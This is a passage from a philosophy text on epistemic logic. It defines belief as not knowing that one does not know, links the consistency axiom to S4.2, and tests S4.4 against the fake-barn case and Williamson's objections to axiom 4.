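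Suppose first that agent i believes φ. Then she believes that she knows φ, and by consistency she does not believe that she doesn't know it. Since knowledge implies belief, she does not know that she doesn't know it, so M_i K_i φ is true.

Now suppose she does not believe φ. Then she knows that she does not believe it. She also knows that knowledge implies belief, so by axiom K she knows that she does not know φ. Therefore M_i K_i φ is false.

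We can therefore replace B_i φ with M_i K_i φ. The consistency axiom for belief, B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬φ, then becomes M_i K_i φ → ¬M_i K_i ¬φ, which is equivalent to the S4.2 axiom. In S5, M_i K_i φ is equivalent to K_i φ, so belief would again be the same as knowledge.

S4.4 goes further by applying the S5 axiom only to truths. If φ is true and an agent cannot rule out that she knows it, then she does know it. This allows for Carla's mistake, because what she believes about her phone is false. But it gives the wrong result for the person looking at the only real barn in the valley. They believe that they know it is a barn, so if their beliefs are consistent, they do not know that they lack this knowledge. Since the building is a barn, S4.4 implies that they know it is one, which advocates of safety deny.

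Someone who agrees with Williamson must reject all of these systems, because they all include 4. Someone who also accepts the objections to symmetry must reject B, which leaves only K, T and D among the axioms discussed here.
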